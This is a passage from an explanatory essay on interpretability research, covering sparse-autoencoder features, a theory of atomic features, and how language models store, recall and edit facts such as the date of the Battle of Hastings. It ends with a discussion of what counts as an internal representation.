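SAEs also don't reliably learn the same latents. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents when only their random starting values differ. Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared dictionaries from two separately trained copies of their small model. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. The latents matched better than the neurons did, but the two dictionaries still differed substantially.

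Another response is to train dictionaries of several sizes together instead of looking for one correct size. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues in 2025, nest dictionaries inside one another like the Russian dolls they are named after, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself. If the "Asia" latent in the smallest dictionary left out India, no later latent could fill the gap in that dictionary's reconstruction. Broad latents can therefore survive alongside narrow ones. However, researchers still choose the dictionary sizes, and that choice influences which levels of detail appear.

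### A theory of atoms

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defended the idea that a model's representations do have basic units. They don't discuss Leask and colleagues' paper, but they address the same doubts about splitting and random seeds. Their starting assumption is that a model's representation of any text is a sum of fixed directions:

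f(x) = z₁(x)**a**₁ + z₂(x)**a**₂ + … + z_M(x)**a**_M

Here x is the text, and z₁(x) is how strongly the first concept is present in it. The model has M concepts, which Peng and colleagues call atoms, but at most K are present in any one text. The directions must also differ enough that one can work out the strengths from the sum.

They then prove that, under a further condition, no other dictionary reproduces the representations as efficiently. Any dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly must use at least K latents on some text. If it has fewer than M latents in total, it must use at least 2K on some text. If it has the same M and K, it contains the same latents, though perhaps in a different order.

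The further condition is richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together in some texts, without any others, and their strengths must vary freely enough that no finite number of simpler patterns covers all the cases. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person could save effort with the single word "sidewalktree". But if they also had to describe a tree standing alone, they would need another word, such as "nosidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be better.

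Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes doesn't meet the condition. It has six atoms, and every object has one colour and one shape, so K is 2. Richness would require every pair of atoms to occur, including red with blue and circle with square, but no object in the example has two colours or two shapes. The strengths don't vary freely either, because each colour or shape is either present or absent. All blue squares therefore produce the same activations, and one latent can reproduce them. If some objects were strongly blue but only vaguely square, and others the reverse, no single direction would fit them all.

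The theorem and the example are therefore compatible, and it matters which one real text resembles more. The theorem is hard to apply to named things. "German" and "scientist" occur in many combinations, but Einstein was always both. A writer can emphasise his physics or his fame, which gives some variation in strength, but no texts describe an Einstein who was never a scientist.

### What a small dictionary recovers

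Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove a second result for this situation, which they call the recovery principle. If an SAE allows the right number of active latents, it recovers the most common atoms first, and a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. It is guaranteed to recover an atom if

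p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the share of texts in which the atom occurs, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. It also conflicts with the conjecture from 2023, on which small dictionaries contain blurred versions of the true units. Here they contain many of the true units themselves.

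The guarantee is weak. If an atom's share falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

The principle also assumes that any atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom, which is false when one concept implies another. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a version for families with one parent and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent available for this family learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can have a separate latent for each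 concept, including "pet". Peng and colleagues call the mixtures "molecules", and they interpret splitting and absorption as the two-latent case.

On this account, the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio have similar directions because each contains some of a common atom for the area. A larger dictionary that allowed more latents to be active at once should separate that atom from what is specific to each landmark.

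Einstein doesn't fit the family version as stated, because he would have several parents, including "scientist" and "German". Even in simple families, the theory determines when each latent is active but not its exact direction. If every text about dogs is also about pets, an SAE can subtract some of the "pet" direction from "dog" and activate "pet" more strongly to keep the sum the same. The meta-SAE results depend on directions, so there may be no single correct answer to how much "scientist" is in the Einstein direction.

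### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search systems use to find texts on similar subjects. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings, and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

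If small dictionaries recover true atoms, many of their latents should reappear in every larger one. The table shows the percentage that did. In the main experiment, the number of active latents rose from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. The last two columns give the results when the SAE being checked also had 128 active latents.

| Latents in SAE | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
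|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 41.0 |
| 4,096 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 41.5 |

Peng and colleagues emphasise a figure of about 70 per cent, which is for dictionaries of size 4,096. The figure is lower at the other two sizes in the table. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, though this pattern was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Random seeds may explain some of the losses. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAEs from different starting values, 91.8 per cent of latents had a match at size 512 and 87.0 per cent at 4,096, but only 54.5 per cent at 32,768. At 32,768, nearly as many latents persisted after an increase in size as after a change of seed.

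SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections, and between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched. Directions from principal component analysis typically matched about 1 per cent of the time, and at most 15 per cent. However, one collection contained all the texts in the other four, which probably raised the 59 per cent figure.

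The theory's most surprising prediction is that broad concepts lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this on word prefixes, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At each level, from broad to narrow, the best single latent for a concept was on average most accurate in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The letter A shows the loss and return most clearly. The next table gives the percentage of words on which the "begins with A" latent was active in the Gemini SAEs.

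| Words beginning with | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96.2 | 23.6 | 95.0 |
| ah | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ap | 87.7 | 33.9 | 93.2 |
| as | 99.3 | 38.8 | 98.0 |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 active latents, the same number as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so the letter A returned partly because that limit was relaxed.

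The largest Gemini dictionary also contained both broad and narrow latents. Peng and colleagues checked which latents were active together and found 114,762 pairs in which one was active in most of the cases where the other was, and in many more. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. If ordinary SAEs learn both kinds of latent when they are large enough, the nested structure of a Matryoshka SAE is less necessary.

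Small dictionaries, by contrast, sometimes had broad latents that didn't represent a broad concept. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. The "transform" latent mixes subjects that share a word, so it isn't a broader concept in the way that "San Francisco" is broader than "Golden Gate Bridge".

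### What remains in dispute

Both groups accept that small dictionaries are incomplete. The recovery principle predicts the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found, since a larger dictionary should add rarer atoms. Both groups also find that many latents stay much the same from one dictionary size to the next.

Leask and colleagues argue that latents should become less atomic as a dictionary grows, because it has room for more combinations, like the nine coloured shapes. Peng and colleagues think combinations are a sign that the dictionary is too small or allows too few active latents, and that they should break up as both numbers increase. The letter prefixes provide some evidence for the second view. Among 22 latents for prefixes beginning with A, the median similarity between directions was 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one of 131,072.

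The experiments don't settle the matter, partly because they differ in the number of active latents, which Peng and colleagues consider crucial. The GPT-2 SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active latents at every size, while the number in the embedding SAEs rose fourfold. Peng and colleagues could therefore say that the large GPT-2 dictionaries were forced to form molecules. Leask and colleagues could reply that a latent can persist across dictionaries without being atomic. For example, if trees always stood beside sidewalks in the training text, every dictionary might contain "sidewalktree".

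The models also differ. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generate text, and the SAEs are applied to activations that later layers use to predict the next word, which may be why spelling appears in the breakdown of Einstein. An embedding summarises a whole text and is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Subjects such as jazz or potatoes might separate more cleanly in embeddings than in the middle of a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the internal activations of language models next.

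Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and doubt that training larger SAEs will find them. One could test this by training larger dictionaries on GPT-2, increasing the number of active latents along with dictionary size, and running a meta-SAE on each. If Peng and colleagues are right, "scientist" and "German" should gradually drop out of the Einstein direction and activate as separate latents, leaving something specific to him. If Leask and colleagues are right, the extra latents should represent even narrower combinations, such as Einstein at Princeton.

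## A single historical fact: stored, recalled and edited

The fact that the Battle of Hastings was fought in 1066 is a proposition, unlike Einstein or the Golden Gate Bridge. It connects a battle to a year, so a network that represents it needs more than a state for the battle and a state for the year.

A language model might have this fact in three senses. Its weights might store the fact, so that the model can give the date whenever a prompt calls for it. Its activations might carry the fact while the model recalls it. And the model might treat the fact as true, rather than as a supposition or a line from a novel. Researchers often call all three "knowledge", but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

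### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes looking for a model's concepts, such as Hastings, from looking for its propositional attitudes, such as believing or supposing a proposition. On one standard view, a proposition is a structure made of concepts.

The concepts active in a system don't determine which proposition it represents. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, states for Hastings and 1066 could both be active while a model reads that the battle did *not* take place in 1066, or that a monk born in 1066 later visited Hastings.

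Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive. For example, a sleeping historian still has the dispositional belief that the battle took place in 1066. He suggests that a network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones.

Someone who believes a proposition arguably also believes, in the dispositional sense, that either it or any other proposition is true, which makes the number of beliefs infinite. Someone who knows the date of the Battle of Hastings also knows that it was not fought in 1067 or any later year. A network has a finite number of weights, so most of the facts it knows in this sense can't have their own place in the weights. The date itself might have one, with the rest following from it.

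### Binding a battle to its date

Suppose a text gives the dates of two English battles, 1066 for Hastings and 1264 for Lewes, and the model represents the text by adding up a vector for each concept:

**r** = **h** + **l** + **d**₁₀₆₆ + **d**₁₂₆₄

A text that swapped the dates would produce the same sum. Wattenberg and Viégas make this point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) with the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. The sum records which concepts are present but not how they are related. Connecting the concepts is called binding.

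One remedy they describe is to pass each vector through a different matrix before adding. An ordered pair of vectors **x** and **y** becomes A**x** + B**y**, which generally differs from A**y** + B**x**. This is enough for the duck and the capybara. But for the two battles, using one matrix for battles and another for dates would give A(**h** + **l**) + B(**d**₁₀₆₆ + **d**₁₂₆₄), which is the same when the dates are swapped. The network would need separate matrices for the first and second battle, or a way to combine each date with its battle.

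One such way is a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another and arranges the results in a grid. Let 1066 be (1, 0) and 1264 be (0, 1), and let the roles "date of Hastings" and "date of Lewes" also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The grid has a row for each year and a column for each battle. Adding the products for the correct text puts a 1 in the cell for 1066 and Hastings and another in the cell for 1264 and Lewes. The swapped text puts the 1s in the other two cells.

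McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn something like this. They built a model whose vectors are tensor products by design, apart from a final linear transformation, and trained it to match a network's own vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the artificial ones. If the network still behaves normally, the formula has captured the information it needs.

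The behaviour of small networks trained to manipulate lists changed little, and McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven large language models. They could also edit this structure. When they changed the role of "clever" in a model's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The method also worked for combinations missing from its training. It could construct vectors for sentences with "scientist" as the subject after training only on sentences in which it was not.

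McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence against a separate unit for every pairing of a word with a role, which would also require an enormous number of units. If facts work the same way, the model has a state for 1066 that it can attach to many roles, and it assembles the proposition about Hastings when needed. But the prompt supplies the structure in the doctor and lawyer example, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same format for a date it has to retrieve from its weights.

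Chalmers describes another approach, by Feng and colleagues, which again works on claims stated in the text, such as "Greg lives in Italy". One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. The third probe works because the vectors for a name and its country have similar values in one part of the activation space, which Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace.

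Binding can also mislead researchers who look for one direction per concept. If a network represents pairs by adding A**y** to **x**, a sparse autoencoder may find two latents for 1066, one for each position in the pair, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A network might also bind by reference, storing a label that points to another token. A researcher who found the label's direction could not then connect it with any battle or date. Wattenberg and Viégas present both as possibilities, and say it is an open question whether real networks produce echoes in this way.

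### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper, proposed that a handful of neurons express each stored fact. It studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. The version used has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, for a total of 36,864.

In "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers", Dai et al. gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so they repeated the process with other phrasings and kept only the neurons that turned up for most of them.

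This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. The neurons were also more active when a text expressed the fact than when it only mentioned the same things. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that said so and 1.27 on one that called Dublin the country's most iconic destination.

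The small number of neurons is less informative than it looks, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. Some neurons were also shared between facts. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons for Dublin may therefore have more to do with capitals than with Ireland.

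Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output weights of these neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added the vector for the new one, multiplied by eight. The model's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases, but to the intended answer in only 34.4 per cent. The same edit to random neurons never produced the intended answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). It found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made the model less likely to use other plural words, such as "several" and "both". But it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with plural nouns though it is not grammatically plural. The probabilities shifted, but the model's choice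 between the singular and plural word changed in at most 5.2 per cent of cases.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which affect which words appear together but are not knowledge. Their experiment shows that the method isn't specific to facts. But a neuron can represent plurality imperfectly, and finding a neuron for grammar doesn't mean that no neuron represents a fact. The low success rate of the edits is a better objection to the idea that a few neurons contain a whole fact.

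### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where a model retrieves a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. For Hastings, it would work as follows.

1. Give the model "The Battle of Hastings was fought in the year" and record the activations at every token and layer.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the vectors for "the Battle of Hastings" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which battle the prompt is about, so the probability of 1066 falls.
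3. Run the noisy version once more, but restore the original activations at one token in one layer. Measure how much of the probability returns, then repeat for every other token and layer.

If the probability of 1066 is 0.90 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.35 after restoring one state, that state has an effect of 0.30.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the feed-forward layers, whose outputs at that token had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, also had a strong effect, and attention mattered more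 there.

They proposed that recall has two steps. When the model reaches the end of the subject's name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add information about the subject. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the position where the answer begins.

These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. At "Hastings", nothing earlier in this prompt shows that the question is about a year, and it could still be about who won. The state that helps to restore 1066 must therefore be a state for the battle that includes its date, or a way of obtaining it, along with much else.

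### Rewriting the weights

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by trying to insert false facts. The second half of a feed-forward layer is a matrix of weights, W. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W as a memory that converts keys into values. The key, **k**, is the pattern of neuron activations in the layer, and the value, W**k**, is the vector that the layer outputs.

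To move the battle to 1067, ROME first finds the key for Hastings, **k**\*, by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of the name over 50 random contexts. It then searches for a value, **v**\*, that makes the model predict 1067 when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also tries to keep the model's continuations of "The Battle of Hastings is a" the same, so that Hastings remains a battle. Finally, it changes W so that **k**\* produces **v**\*. After the edit, the output for any key **k** is

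new output = W**k** + m(**k**) × (**v**\* − W**k**\*)

where m(**k**) measures how closely **k** matches the key for Hastings. It is 1 for the Hastings key itself, so the output there is exactly **v**\*. The exact formula is

m(**k**) = (C⁻¹**k**\*) · **k** / (C⁻¹**k**\*) · **k**\*

where C is a matrix that describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia. Including it reduces interference with what the layer already stores.

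This small example leaves out C. The key for Hastings is (1, 0), its current value is (3, 1) and its new value should be (5, 2), a difference of (2, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1) has a match of 0, so its value stays the same. A similar battle with the key (0.8, 0.6) has a match of 0.8, so its value shifts by (1.6, 0.8), and the model may get its date wrong too. The change to W is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

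To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled a set of false statements called CounterFact. The table gives results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL, as percentages. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, for the original prompt and for rewordings. The last column shows how often it still favoured the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

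| Method | False answer favoured | Favoured after rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME also changed the model's free-form text. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, both before and after the edit.

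An inserted fact therefore has its own vehicle, the rank-one change, which an experimenter could subtract to restore the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the mathematical form of this change can help identify which layer someone has edited. But it doesn't follow that the true date has a similar vehicle. Training adjusts all the weights over a huge number of texts, and ROME adds its change to the trained weights without first finding and deleting whatever produced 1066.

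### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already recalled correctly. For many facts, tracing identified layers outside the range that editing methods normally change. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

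At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME works so well in GPT-J that there is little variation in its success for tracing to explain. It achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little under other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to rewordings. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, reasoning that a fact should be easier to erase if one knows where it is. Across all the kinds of edit they tried, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of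 the variation.

Hase and colleagues explain this by proposing that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, their edits are evidence that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original one. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing, which shows where the activations carry information about the answer, serves a different purpose from editing, which shows where a change in the weights will alter the answer.

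### What an edit leaves unchanged

A historian who learned that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 would have to revise other beliefs. William the Conqueror's coronation, on Christmas Day 1066, would come before the battle that won him the throne, and the 900th anniversary would move from 1966 to 1967. If an edit changes the proposition that a model accepts, some of these consequences should follow.

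*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of tests for whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to make those changes. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits carried over to rewordings about 90 per cent of the time but to implications only about 50 per cent. For instance, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should then say they studied in Boston, not Dublin.

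Niu and colleagues added two tests. The first replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, it still output "dentist" for tooth pain. The second reversed the fact. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued from "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada's federalist system of government". In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, at least 96 per cent of edits succeeded on the original prompt, but scores on the new tests were much lower.

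Not every failure to reverse a fact counts against the edit. Niu and colleagues report that the edited model continued to describe Rome as the capital of Italy. But the edit made Rome the capital of Canada without changing Italy's capital, so that answer is still true in the altered world. Moving the Battle of Hastings to 1067 would raise the same problem, because many things happened that year and a model asked to name one needn't choose the battle. The answers about Ottawa and toothache are better evidence, because they conflict directly with the new fact.

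Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction, and infer that models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from its reversal. Chalmers gives a similar example. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model doesn't answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked to name a tower in Rome. ROME thus changes something narrower than a proposition, closer to a rule for what to write after "Hastings" when a date should come next. A model might need two such rules for one fact, and a third for text that uses another name for the battle.

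The tests provide less evidence about the facts that a model learned in training. An unedited model may have been trained on thousands of sentences that give the date of the Battle of Hastings, in many different wordings and alongside its consequences. Its weights might therefore connect that fact to others much better than a ROME edit can. Most of the evidence also concerns places, professions and similar facts with short verbal answers. Dai and colleagues tested only one-word answers, and Meng and colleagues say that they did not investigate numerical knowledge.

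### Recalling the date

In the later paper *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues add detail to the two-step account by describing three stages of recall. First, early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the state at the end of its name. Then information about the relation, such as a request for a date, moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token extracts the matching attribute from the subject. This agrees with what the word order implies, that the model would gather many attributes at "Hastings" and only later select 1066.

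Models do not recall every fact in the same way. Niu and colleagues found that many causal traces lack a clear division between an early feed-forward stage and a late attention stage. Hernandez and colleagues' linear formula worked for only some relations, so a model may extract some attributes more simply than others.

Models can also chain recalled facts together. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. In the researchers' diagram, however, the fact that Dallas is in Texas is a connection from the Dallas units to the Texas units and has no unit of its own.

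The weights used to recall facts may still differ as a group from those used for general skills. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo and colleagues, separates a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when they change. Weight directions that many inputs use tend to have high curvature, while those that matter only for particular memorised passages have low curvature. Removing the low-curvature directions made models much less able to recite memorised text. It also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from information in the prompt. This suggests that recalling the date of Hastings depends on more specialised weights than reasoning does, although the experiment doesn't isolate the weights for one date.

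### A date as a position in time

The evidence so far concerns 1066 as an answer attached to Hastings, as "Dublin" is to Ireland, but years also have an order that a network could use. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 models as the models processed the names of historical figures, the titles of creative works and news headlines. The probes could estimate when each person died or when each work or headline appeared. Gurnee and Tegmark argue that the models represent time linearly, and in much the same way for different kinds of thing.

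A probe of this kind has the form

year ≈ **w** · **a** + c

where **a** is the activation vector at the name, **w** is a direction that is the same for everything, and c is a constant. If the Battle of Hastings has a position on this direction, the model doesn't need a separate unit for the claim that it took place in 1066. The date would be one coordinate of the state for the battle, just as a point on a map has a latitude without having a label for it. The vehicle would be the battle's position on a scale that it shares with the Beatles and the Magna Carta. This would also make some of the consequences easy to represent, since a battle at 1066 is automatically earlier than one at 1264.

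A probe that is wrong by 20 years still shows that a model places events in roughly the right order, but it isn't precise enough to explain how the model answers "1066" rather than 1065 or 1067. The general direction might supply the century, while a more specific association supplies the exact year.

An experimenter could test the two accounts by gradually steering the state at "Hastings" along the time direction. If the model reads the date from that direction, its answers should move smoothly, perhaps from 1066 to 1070 and then 1100. If it relies on a specific association, it should keep answering 1066 until the steering is strong enough to disrupt that association. They could also use ROME to move a dozen events a century later and compare the changes to their value vectors. If the first account is right, these changes should point in similar directions, because each is the same shift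 along one scale.

### Which sense has a vehicle of its own

The stored fact has the best claim to being called a representation. ROME shows that a single, separable change to the weights can make a model give a new date for one battle and leave most others unchanged. The evidence is weaker for facts learned in training. Knowledge neurons influence particular answers, but facts share them, and controlling them usually fails to replace one answer with another. A network might well have weights that matter mainly for the date of Hastings, but nobody has shown that they are separate from the weights that store other information about the battle. Even the fact that ROME inserts is only a one-way association from a name to an answer.

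When the model recalls the date of the Battle of Hastings, it probably represents the fact with a temporary combination of states. It uses the same state at "Hastings" for every question about the battle, and the same state for 1066 for every other event of that year. The way the two are bound is specific to the proposition, and McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that networks bind them by a general method rather than with a unit for each pair. The combination can represent the proposition even if no part of it is reserved for that purpose, much as a sentence can state a fact in words that all have other uses.

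There is even less evidence of a separate vehicle for accepting the fact as true. Causal tracing and editing both measure the answers a model gives, but Hernandez and colleagues found that a model can write a false capital while its activations contain the true one. Chalmers notes that causal tracing currently applies only to something like belief, and not to other attitudes such as goals and probabilities. To find acceptance, researchers would have to hold the proposition fixed and vary the attitude, for example by comparing a model's activations when it asserts, supposes and denies that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Any difference would probably appear for other claims too. It would then be a general marker of truth or commitment that the model applies to whatever proposition it has assembled, not a vehicle for this one.

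## What makes an internal state a representation

In each of the five cases, researchers found something in a network that they could detect or change, such as neurons that are more active on code or a vector that makes a model name capitals. Whether these things count as representations depends on how broadly the word is defined, and the usual definition in most of machine learning is very broad.

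### The liberal usage

Under the liberal usage described earlier, any pattern of activations counts as a representation. *Conditional probing* (2021), for example, uses the word for the output of a deterministic function applied to a text, such as the activations for one token in a layer of BERT.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that it is sound engineering practice to use "representation" for whatever form a model gives its data internally so that it can work with them. For example, an image classifier that learns from raw pixels may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. Engineers can describe, compare and modify these layers without deciding what makes an edge detector stand for edges.

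Landau and Keren object when researchers draw larger conclusions from the engineering sense. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured how far two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The match grew closer as models became larger and better, even between models that handle different kinds of data, and Huh and colleagues suggested that models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that the measurements show that models organise information in similar ways, but don't show what any of their states stand for. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues prove that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, much of the match disappeared.

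*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes a harsher complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey. If every causal step between a network's input and its output counts as a representation, then saying that a network works using representations only means that something inside it caused its behaviour. Ramsey called this "an utterly vacuous outlook". On the liberal usage, every computation in the network involves representations, including all five cases.

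Calling any activation a representation does no harm when an engineer just needs a name for the activations in layer 12. But interpretability researchers also use representations to explain behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines BERT wrongly classifying the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation could be false even though BERT has activations for "waltzes", so "representation" must have a stricter meaning here.

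### How settled the word is in other sciences

Neuroscientists and psychologists have used the word for much longer, but they don't seem to have a precise definition that interpretability could borrow. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of 736 researchers, including philosophers. Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity changed when someone saw a picture, usually of a face. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, six ways of describing the activity.

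A large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity in the experiments *represented* the pictures. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them.

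Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions to see what mattered:

- It made very little difference whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Researchers agreed more with the descriptions when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses. For the word "represents", the effect was clear only among psychologists.
- Saying that a larger network used the area's activity to recognise faces had no detectable effect on whether participants called it a representation.
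- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

The result about neurons and areas concerns the size of the state that does the representing, rather than how specific its content is. Still, it suggests that these researchers have no firm expectations about the scale at which representations occur. The results about use and error are more surprising, because most philosophers consider both essential to representation.

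Participants read only a brief description, and a scientist might reasonably withhold judgement about a single experiment. In a reply, Richmond (2023) argues that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without dividing all neural activity into representations and non-representations. He takes Favela and Machery to be rejecting the concept, although they say they are neutral between reforming it and dropping it. *What are we talking about?*, which introduces a series of essays on representation, calls for a taxonomy of the word's uses that need not favour any theory.

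### Carrying information

Harding and Yetman both begin with the requirement that a representation carry information about what it represents. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or the uncertainty about its value, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains when Y is known. Entropy is measured here in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a constant has an entropy of 0.

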